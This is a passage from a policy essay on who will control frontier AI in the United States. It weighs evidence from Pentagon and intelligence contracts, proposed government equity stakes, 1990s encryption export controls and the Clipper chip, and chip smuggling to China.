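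Knowing the law's thresholds would make the charge easier to judge. Sacks would have a stronger case if the law covered everyone who trained a useful model. A law covering only the handful of companies that train the largest models would do little to exclude small competitors. Either way, a company executive had published a detailed plan two months before the deadline for the government's own task force. That gives the companies influence over the law, even if the law takes some decisions away from them.

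### Thierer's case and the AI Now Institute's

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that companies should keep control because the internet succeeded through "permissionless innovation", meaning that entrepreneurs could try a new product without first asking an official. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so he wants many companies to experiment and most of them to be free to fail. He argues that a government that owned AI companies would have to choose which designs and uses to support. Companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials, who might influence what AI systems tell the public. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations to public ownership. He also observes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies a few years ago.

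The history of the internet supports part of this. Small access providers flourished and anyone could put up a website, though both relied on TCP/IP and years of public spending. The best evidence for permissionless innovation comes from companies that used the backbone, and the behaviour of the few companies that owned it provides much less.

In AI, the nearest equivalent to those small companies is a startup that builds a product on another company's model. If that company keeps the weights on its own servers, the startup does need that company's permission. Thierer makes a good case for letting newcomers compete, but that is different from leaving control with the companies that already have it. His argument is also about what should happen, so it is only of limited use for forecasting what will.

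The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks the leading companies already depend on political favour. It says they use the race with China to win "patronage" from the state and to resist regulation. Industry opponents used the race as an argument against a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. OpenAI has told the government that letting AI developers train on copyrighted work is a matter of national security. In the institute's view, calling a company strategically important also makes it harder for the government to let that company fail.

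Thierer and the institute both worry about companies that prosper by pleasing officials. Thierer expects public ownership to produce them, whereas the institute sees them in an industry that is still almost entirely private. The spending figures partly support Thierer, since private money pays for nearly all the construction and the companies would be large even without subsidies. The institute has a better case on regulation, because the federal government has put few binding duties on the companies, and fear of falling behind China has been one of the main arguments against adding more.

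The institute acknowledges that export controls complicate its account. The race with China helped model developers, but it also led the government to close a large market to Nvidia, which lobbied against the restrictions. The companies do not all want the same rules, so the government can side with some against others.

### What the companies need from the government

The main reply to the argument from dependence is that AI companies also depend on governments. For instance, they need electricity, and getting it involves public authorities. Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana involves three new gas-fired generating units with a combined capacity of 2,260 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, about as much as two large nuclear reactors. Utilities generally need state regulators' approval for such plants, and a data centre also needs local building permits.

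The AI Now Institute reports that OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government did not give it enough support. The threat was weaker than it sounded, because a company that builds abroad may still need an American export licence for its chips. The United States requires such licences for the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI plans a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi.

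These powers are split among many authorities, which limits their use. A county can refuse a building permit, but the company can try another county. A utility regulator can delay a power station but has no say over what the data centre is used for. The export office has more direct power, though mostly over what goes abroad. A president who wanted to change how a company trained its models could not easily combine these powers in a single order.

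The companies' finances could give the government another way to gain control. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that, of the five companies investing the most, all but Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Such companies depend on the confidence of lenders and shareholders. If they lost it, they might need public money, and the government could attach conditions to a rescue. But investors are still willing to fund AI companies. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale, about 29 times the federal request for AI research.

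Government customers matter less to AI companies. Moran reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, despite its dispute with the Pentagon. Other buyers more than made up for whatever the dispute cost it, though a company that relied more on defence work might not do as well.

The argument from dependence is weakest where it assumes that whoever builds a technology will control it. The Food and Drug Administration does not develop the medicines it regulates and could not replace the companies that do, but it can keep a new drug off the market until it is satisfied with the evidence. A government that never learns to build AI models could similarly decide whether companies may release theirs. It would need a law giving it that power, and many more specialists than CAISI can afford. The companies would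 probably still decide what to build.

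## The view that state and companies will merge their power

Some people expect the state and AI companies to become so dependent on each other that they act as one, so they think it is a mistake to ask which will control AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote in June 2026 that nationalizing AI would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" (reported in Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026).

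Each side has things the other needs. The companies have the models, the specialists and most of the money. The government has secret data, the power to license exports, and the legal authority to spy and fight wars.

People who hold this view worry that the state and companies would both escape checks that worked while they were separate. Congress has to approve government spending, purchasing law normally makes agencies consider competing bids, and the Constitution limits searches. A company has to deal with rivals, regulators, lawsuits and employees who may refuse to do a job. If a company does the government's work under a secret contract, Congress and the courts see less of that work. If the government profits from a company, government regulators have a reason to be less strict with it.

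### Military and intelligence contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype military AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which the news site got by suing the government. All four companies agreed to provide their best models and advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, so they were helping a customer decide how to use their own products. The Pentagon could in turn brief them on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for adopting AI. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future models, which Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called a conflict of interest.

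Another agreement, dated 27 February 2026, allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside the military, including at the commands that direct wars. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them because it had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, permits "lawful operational use" and gives no dollar amounts.

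Outsiders have trouble finding out what the companies agreed to. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording when the company objected. A government lawyer first told The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, that the document was the signed contract, then took this back after the site contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon blacked out the corresponding passage in the February agreement before releasing it.

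The Pentagon still earmarks only a small share of its budget for AI firms. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked for nine AI firms in the last fiscal year, or about 0.6% of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion. Some of the nine were counted only because they owned a large share of a company with a contract. The nine firms' spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over the past decade.

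The Pentagon increasingly buys software through "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from the usual purchasing rules. It made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and had 7,400 agreements worth $18 billion in 2024. They let it sign a contract in months instead of years, but the main public database of government contracts leaves them out. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department did not know how many it had. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing who encouraged some of these agreements, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they are ideal for sweetheart deals.

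About half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the National Security Agency and help it adapt the company's Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, citing the Financial Times. It is unclear whether they take part in live operations. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

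This is official policy. In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI with his own, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". It also directs them to partner with willing companies to help secure the most advanced AI, which may include help with vetting staff and protecting data centres.

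### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to apply AI to science, joins the state and companies in work that doesn't involve weapons. It supported 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time and access to models. Nvidia pledged $1 billion of this, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

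Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work on the Genesis Mission. Lawmakers have until 11 December to agree on a budget or extend the current one. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that the shortage of money is "why partnerships are important" (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

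Gil's answer is reasonable for a scientist who needs computers, but it also illustrates the argument about lost checks. Congress controls agencies largely through their budgets, and corporate gifts let an agency do work that Congress has not funded. Nvidia, the largest donor, needs the same administration's permission to sell its best chips to China. This does not show that Nvidia gets anything in return for its gift, and Congress still has enough control to leave Gil short of money.

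### Shares, vetoes and a cut of chip sales

By June 2026 the Trump administration held stakes of some kind in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg cites. None of the leading AI model developers has yet given it one. The main arrangements and proposals differ greatly in how much control they would give the government:

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Position in early December 2026 |
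|---|---|---|
| Intel stake, August 2025 | 9.9% of the shares, no board seat | Completed |
| US Steel golden share, June 2025 | A veto over some plant closures and other decisions | In place; it kept an Illinois plant open |
| Chip sales to China, from August 2025 | First 15% of revenue from some chips, later a 25% tariff on others | Tariff introduced in January 2026 |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% of its equity, through a public fund | No deal announced |
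| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50% of the largest AI companies, with votes and board seats | Not passed |

In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. About two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government a stake, and Tan kept his job. The government paid with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to Intel, including $3.2 billion for a programme to make military chips. It also promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the shares give the president less influence over Intel than he had when he was threatening its chief executive.

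The golden share in US Steel cost the government nothing, but it lets the president stop the company from closing certain plants or moving production abroad. In September 2025 the company told about 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly warned the company's chief executive that the government would use its veto, and the company reversed its decision. A similar share in an AI company could let a president block the release of a model or stop the company from withdrawing one.

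The arrangement for chips is odder, because the US government earns money by approving sales that it restricted for reasons of national security. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in exchange for export licences. This was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the government found a firmer legal basis for charging for the more powerful H200. These chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government charges a 25% import tariff on them.

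Sam Altman first proposed a government stake in OpenAI in 2025, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. By July 2026 the company was suggesting that each leading American AI company put 5% of its equity into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money, as Ziady reported in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026). A 5% stake in OpenAI was then worth $42.6 billion, and would be worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The plan might need an act of Congress, and it is unclear whether the other companies support it.

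Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take a 50% public stake in AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares. Three days after Sanders announced the bill, Trump said of a public stake in AI companies, "It would be a beautiful thing." Lichtenberg presents this as agreement with Sanders, but the stake OpenAI has discussed with officials is voluntary and a tenth of the size.

### Owner, customer and regulator

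Kalash argues that a government cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once unless it strictly separates those roles. Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI and its testers found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Delaying the release would protect the public, but it would lower the value of the government's shares and might keep the Pentagon waiting for a model it wanted. The testers might still recommend a delay, but their superiors would have two new reasons to overrule them.

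Companies with a government partner may also gain an advantage over their rivals, as ANS did when NSF let it sell commercial access to the backbone. Reflection, the least established of the eight companies in the May agreements, has money from 1789 Capital. The president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner there and led the deal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists treats this as a warning sign of self-dealing, though it does not show that he influenced the contract. Sacks, who warned about the fusion of state and corporate power, helps lead the president's science advisory council while investing in defence technology.

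The government can also use its contracts to influence what models say. A Pentagon policy from January 2026 bars "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with a model's answers, according to the legal site LexBlog. The June memorandum forbids national-security agencies to use AI that embeds ideological bias, and directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. The law firm McCarter & English (2026) advises companies that want federal business to be ready to demonstrate neutrality. Officials decide what counts as bias, and if a company trains one model for everybody, a change made to satisfy them could also affect the answers the public gets. These rules give companies a motive to please officials, but they are not evidence that any company has changed its public model to do so.

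A supplier that can say no may be a check on the government, and the Pentagon wants to remove that check. Under its January policy, a company's usage rules should not forbid anything the law allows. But some domestic surveillance is legal, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* points out, so a promise to obey the law may not rule it out. OpenAI says its agreement does prohibit mass domestic surveillance.

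The government replies that elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight, which is a serious argument. The June memorandum requires contracts to ensure that no company can switch off or alter a system that troops depend on. Khlaaf fears military models with few safeguards, but she also objects to companies making decisions about war that belong to the state. Congress could settle some of this dispute by writing limits into law, so that no one would have to trust officials or executives to set them.

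### A public fund without votes

Kalash's remedy is the walled-off fund with few or no votes in the companies. Ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no say in it, and it would either stay off company boards or appoint independent directors whose only job was to look after the investment. The companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in government contracts and no automatic rescue if they failed.

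The last condition could become important. OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to Lichtenberg, who calls a government stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". Private investors are still willing to invest, but OpenAI lowered the target for its latest fundraising from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion. A government that already owned shares would find it harder to let the company fail.

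The fund would also give the government a financial interest in high share prices, though a small stake makes that interest weak. If a fund held 5% of OpenAI and paid out 5% of its value each year, roughly as Alaska's does, each American would get about $9 a year. Few voters would oppose a safety law to protect that payment. A fund holding half of both OpenAI and Anthropic, at their November valuations, would pay each American about $240 a year, which politicians might hesitate to reduce.

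The more serious weakness of Kalash's plan is that most of the government's influence does not come from shares. Trump put pressure on Intel's chief executive before the government owned any of the company, and the Pentagon influences AI companies as a customer. A fund without votes would keep a new stake from adding to that influence, but officials could still use contracts, export licences and public threats, as they do now.

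### Merger or ordinary contracting

Governments have always bought technology from companies, usually without merging with them. Defence contracts helped to build the chip industry in Silicon Valley in the 1950s. By the 1990s, Silicon Valley's newer companies could make much more money selling to consumers, and many lost interest in Pentagon contracts. NSFNET was also a partnership, and it ended when the government withdrew.

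The current partnerships are also useful to the government. In June 2026 an official said that one of Anthropic's models had found weaknesses in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The government presumably wants to learn about such weaknesses before foreign spies do. It has no frontier model of its own, so without the partnerships it would have to forgo this help or spend years trying to build one.

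A reasonable test of whether the state and companies have merged their power is whether either can still stop working with the other. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after it had declared the company a risk, so the change was slow but possible (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Google had left Project Maven in 2018, and other companies continued the work. Under the June memorandum, agencies are to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one.

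The companies can also afford to leave. A $200 million contract spread over two years would bring Anthropic less than a quarter of 1% of its revenue at its 2026 rate. Palantir is much closer to a merger with the state. It grew through government work, and the military now uses its targeting software throughout its forces, but it mostly builds software around other companies' models.

Officials also disagree too much among themselves for the state to merge its power with that of the companies. The NSA kept using Mythos after the Pentagon had blacklisted its maker, Anthropic. Then parts of the NSA lost access to a later version because of an export dispute between Anthropic and the administration, according to Defense One.

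The evidence for a merger is stronger on personnel and secrecy. Company engineers work inside military and intelligence agencies, and in 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as officers, including Palantir's chief technology officer. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are helping to shape the testing and oversight of products they profit from. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon tells Congress and the public too little about its use of AI tools. Some checks can therefore weaken well before the state or the companies lose their independence.

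A company that traded shares for permission to release a model would be much better evidence of merger. In June 2026, while OpenAI was discussing a stake with officials, the White House asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners. The timing raised the possibility of such a trade, but OpenAI released the model to the public in July without having handed over any shares.

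## The view that control will loosen and spread

Controlling frontier AI requires keeping it from other people. Some observers doubt that any government or company can do that for long, because models are easy to copy, rivals catch up within months, and the price of any given ability keeps falling. One precedent is encryption, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued more modestly in March 2025 that the security services would not necessarily take charge of AI, and that companies and civilian officials could continue to make decisions about it in the open.

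### Leicht's case against a security takeover

Leicht was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, an essay by the AI safety advocate Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed that the great powers deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Leicht objected that the essay assumed that the security services would have a leading role.

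Leicht doubted that a government takeover would happen, partly for commercial reasons. Companies could sell each improvement in AI, so investors were paying for the next one without the government's help, whereas the atomic bomb had no consumer market to fund it. A takeover might frighten those investors away and weaken the competition that had put American developers ahead. Leicht also thought that the models of the time were worth more to businesses than to armies, because military systems have to be much more reliable. A takeover would be politically difficult too, because it would cost a great deal and the technology executives in Trump's coalition wanted less spending and interference.

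He still worried that forecasts of a takeover could help bring one about. Defence firms had a reason to make such forecasts, because military contracts tend to last for years, and Wang's company had just won one. Some people who said the government would step in meant only that AI would become very powerful. Leicht joked about the policy groups trying to keep up ("Quick, rename the safety institute!"), and the Trump administration did rename it three months later.

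In early 2025, Leicht could point out that the Pentagon had signed only a few small AI contracts. He could also note that Trump spoke almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits when he launched Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing capacity for OpenAI. Neither is good evidence now, because four leading developers have signed Pentagon contracts and the director of national intelligence chairs Trump's AI task force.

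Leicht's reasons have held up better than his evidence. AI firms still receive under 1% of the Pentagon's budget, private investors still pay for nearly all the computing power, and a call from David Sacks reportedly delayed the order on early access to models.

Leicht's claim that forecasts bring about a takeover is harder to check. The government wrote that order after Anthropic announced Mythos, so a new ability probably moved officials more than any essay did. Leicht had allowed for this, writing that an external shock could outweigh his reasons. But years of forecasts may also have shaped how officials understood Mythos.

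Leicht described a government that could take control but might choose not to. The government did want to control encryption, and had the law on its side, but it failed.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 20th century, governments had the best methods almost to themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a technique that let two people who had never met communicate securely (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which let ordinary people encrypt their email.

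US law classed encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which usually refused one for keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In January 1997 someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The same equipment would have needed about 26 years to break a 56-bit key, but within about two years a group had broken a key of that length in 22 hours.

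Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. But most companies did not want to make one product for Americans and a weaker one for foreigners, so the export limit also affected what Americans could buy. The Congressional Research Service says the Clinton administration used export controls to influence what was sold at home, because it did not want to restrict domestic use directly.

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher chosen by the NSA. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. Two agencies would each hold half of each key and release their halves to investigators who had legal authority to listen. Companies would not have to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many that it would become the standard.

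Only two of the 320 public comments on the idea were favourable, and 80% of Americans polled in March 1994 opposed it. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could disable the part that let investigators in and keep the strong encryption. The administration then tried versions in which private firms held the keys, and offered looser export rules to companies that agreed. Critics called these versions Clipper II and Clipper III.

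Opponents also went to court. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a book about cryptography but needed a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code. Karn, the graduate student Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger each argued that code is speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. The courts disagreed. A judge dismissed Karn's claims in 1996, but in April 2000 an appeals court accepted in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code. The government had already given way by then, so the publicity from the lawsuits probably mattered more than the rulings.

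The US government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 it took commercial encryption off the munitions list and raised the limit on key length to 56 bits, on condition that exporters worked on key escrow. It dropped that condition in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that it would let companies export retail products with keys of almost any length, and it issued the rules in January 2000. Congress never passed a law requiring these changes, but 257 members of the House, well over half, had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls.

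### Why the encryption controls failed

Encryption software was easy to copy, and programmers could rebuild it from a description. In 1998 the American company that owned PGP arranged for a Swiss firm to write its own version from a printed book, which anyone could legally export. A Dutch firm then sold that version under the PGP name.

Foreign customers also had other suppliers. A 1999 survey by George Washington University found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, and at least 167 of those products used strong encryption. When the government refused an American company a licence, the customer often bought elsewhere.

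Finally, businesses needed strong encryption to bank and sell things online. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, forecast in 1998 that the government's policy would cost the economy at least $35 billion by 2002. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a scholarly article on the end of key escrow, concludes that the industry's warnings about lost global growth were the deciding factor. On that account, companies did more to defeat the policy than privacy campaigners or Blaze's discovery.

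A government can lose control of who has a technology and still be better at exploiting it than almost anyone else. The controls helped the government while they lasted, because for years many American companies sold foreigners weakened products whose encryption the NSA could break. The NSA kept spying after it lost the argument, and Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 included its efforts to undermine internet security in other ways.

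### Which of those conditions hold for AI

Published model weights resemble encryption software in most respects, but chips do not:

| | Encryption software, 1990s | Published model weights | Weights a company keeps | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people copy it? | Yes, and run it on any PC | Yes, but the largest need many chips | Only by stealing it | No |
| Are there foreign suppliers? | Hundreds | Yes, mainly Chinese | Yes, but some months behind | Few, and far behind |
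| Do businesses want it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even published weights are less useful to an ordinary person than PGP was. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. At four bits per parameter, the file is about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model would take at least 18 of them. A university or a medium-sized company could manage that, but few households could. Households can run smaller models, though, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models for a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

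The chips come from very few firms. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines TSMC uses. By contrast, the 1999 encryption survey counted more than 512 companies that made or distributed encryption products outside the United States.

Commercial pressure is the condition that chips share most fully with encryption, and it has already had some effect. Nvidia lobbied against the controls, and Trump's decision to let it sell the H200 to China could permit exports of up to one million chips, according to IFP (2026), a Washington think tank. Those chips would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture for itself this year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would exceed everything China could make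 until at least 2028. IFP thinks the rule allows far fewer than that, but a president could change the rule.

### Smuggling, Chinese chips and the American lead

Chips are hard to copy but fairly easy to smuggle. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The stock figures some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers considered the data unreliable.

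Later estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The low figure is based on specific cases from indictments and press investigations, while the higher ones depend on guesses about how much smuggling nobody detects.

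Trade figures also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. The FBI says the men forged documents and set up fake equipment for auditors to inspect.

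The government has charged 17 people in six such investigations under Trump, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. On 17 November, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department in a letter to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after learning that they had diverted chips (ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment on the letter, but said after the Super Micro arrests that strict compliance was a top priority.

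Even so, Chinese companies are very short of computing power. They owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Adding Epoch's middle estimate for smuggling would raise that share to between 7% and 8%, and adding its highest estimate would raise it to about 12%. Two analysts at ChinaTalk separately calculated China's total, one by counting chips and the other by estimating how much work the country's AI industry does. Their results were equivalent to 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100 chips, including computers rented abroad, though ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says both could be wrong.

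China's own chips have not filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of that in SpaceX's largest data centre. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. However, *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

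Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close behind. Every leading model since 2023 has been American, but Chinese ones have trailed by only seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. In July, Kimi K3 came third in one independent ranking, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

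They can do this with so few chips because it takes much less computing power to catch up than to lead. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of ability, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

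The chip controls therefore seem to have kept Chinese companies from taking the lead, though they have still been able to follow the companies ahead of them. Nobody knows how they would have done without the controls. The best evidence that the controls matter is that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about their limited access to chips.

### Last year's models and the newest ones

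Once several developers can match an ability, its price falls quickly. In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For five tests of mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date and calculated what its answers cost. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese report on their study, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. In January 2025, scoring 81% cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

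Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. The paper suggests that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive, but it does not test this.

The estimate has some weaknesses. It covers only three years, developers may train models for well-known tests, and few customers switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, estimates a slower fall, by a factor of five to ten a year. Even at a factor of five, something that costs a dollar today would cost four cents in two years.

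The cost of training frontier models has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Anyone who waits a year can get today's abilities for perhaps a tenth of the price, but very few companies can afford to build the newest models.

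For this reason, the encryption precedent applies much better to last year's models than to the newest ones. No government can recall Kimi K3 or stop people from running it. But a company that keeps its weights secure can decide who uses its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and a government that can pressure the company may share in that decision. Comparisons of released models also leave out any lead companies have in models they hold back.

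A lead of several months can help a great deal with software flaws, because defenders can use the new model to find and fix them before attackers have anything as good. It helps much less against biological weapons, since vaccines and other defences can take years to prepare. If a model makes such weapons easier to build, withholding it only delays the danger unless every other developer that catches up withholds its own.

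Open weights spread access to a model more evenly than they spread power, because the number of copies someone can run still depends on their computing power. Someone with 18 H100s can run one copy of Kimi K3, slowly, while a company with a million chips could run tens of thousands.

They also depend on companies choosing to publish them. Chinese developers use low prices and permissive licences to win users around the world, according to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China. This strategy makes sense for a company that is behind, but one that took the lead might prefer to charge for access. Alibaba already withholds the weights of some of its strongest models.

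American restrictions may make open models more attractive. The Cairo Review argues that each time Washington gains more say over releases, customers have another reason to choose Chinese open models, which seem safer from sudden American intervention. A foreign bank that builds its systems on a closed American model could lose access because of a decision in Washington, as users of Fable 5 briefly did. If the bank instead downloaded an open model and ran it on its own computers, American officials could not shut it off.

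## Whether the two paths really run in opposite directions

The US government has had a larger role in both the internet and AI than most comparisons of the two suggest. They describe the internet as moving from government to companies and AI as moving the other way. But the Pentagon never gave up its own part of the internet, and other agencies later gained new powers over the rest. The government also paid for most American AI research for about 30 years, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

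### The network the military kept

In April 1983 the Pentagon split ARPANET in two, creating a separate military network called MILNET. According to Heiden (1983) in *DoD Network Newsletter No. 23*, the split was meant to protect the military's computers better and to return ARPANET to its original purpose as a small experimental network. Email could still pass freely between the two networks, but a military computer needed permission for each outside computer it shared files with. Engineers finished separating the equipment in September 1984, according to Dennett, Feinler and Perillo's *ARPANET Information Brochure* (1985). The Pentagon still runs MILNET's successor, NIPRNet, for its unclassified traffic.

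The rest of ARPANET also stayed under government control, rather than passing to companies, until DARPA closed it down. A defence agency ran it, DARPA paid for it and decided who could join, and users could not advertise or recruit on it.

The network that companies took over in 1995 belonged to NSF, a civilian science agency. The National Research Council's *Development of the Internet and the World Wide Web* (1999) explains that DARPA was not prepared to support a working network for general use and did not extend ARPANET beyond the institutions it funded. NSF, which had a wider remit, paid in 1980 for the planning of CSNET, a network open to all computer science researchers, and later built NSFNET. The technology therefore passed from military research to civilian science before it reached the market.

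Companies also had large computer networks of their own by the late 1980s. IBM was earning several billion dollars a year from data networking, and CompuServe sold a worldwide service. These closed systems owed little to academic research, and their success made their owners less interested in the internet. The government paid for an open network that eventually beat these private ones, rather than inventing computer networking and handing it to industry.

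### Wiretaps and surveillance

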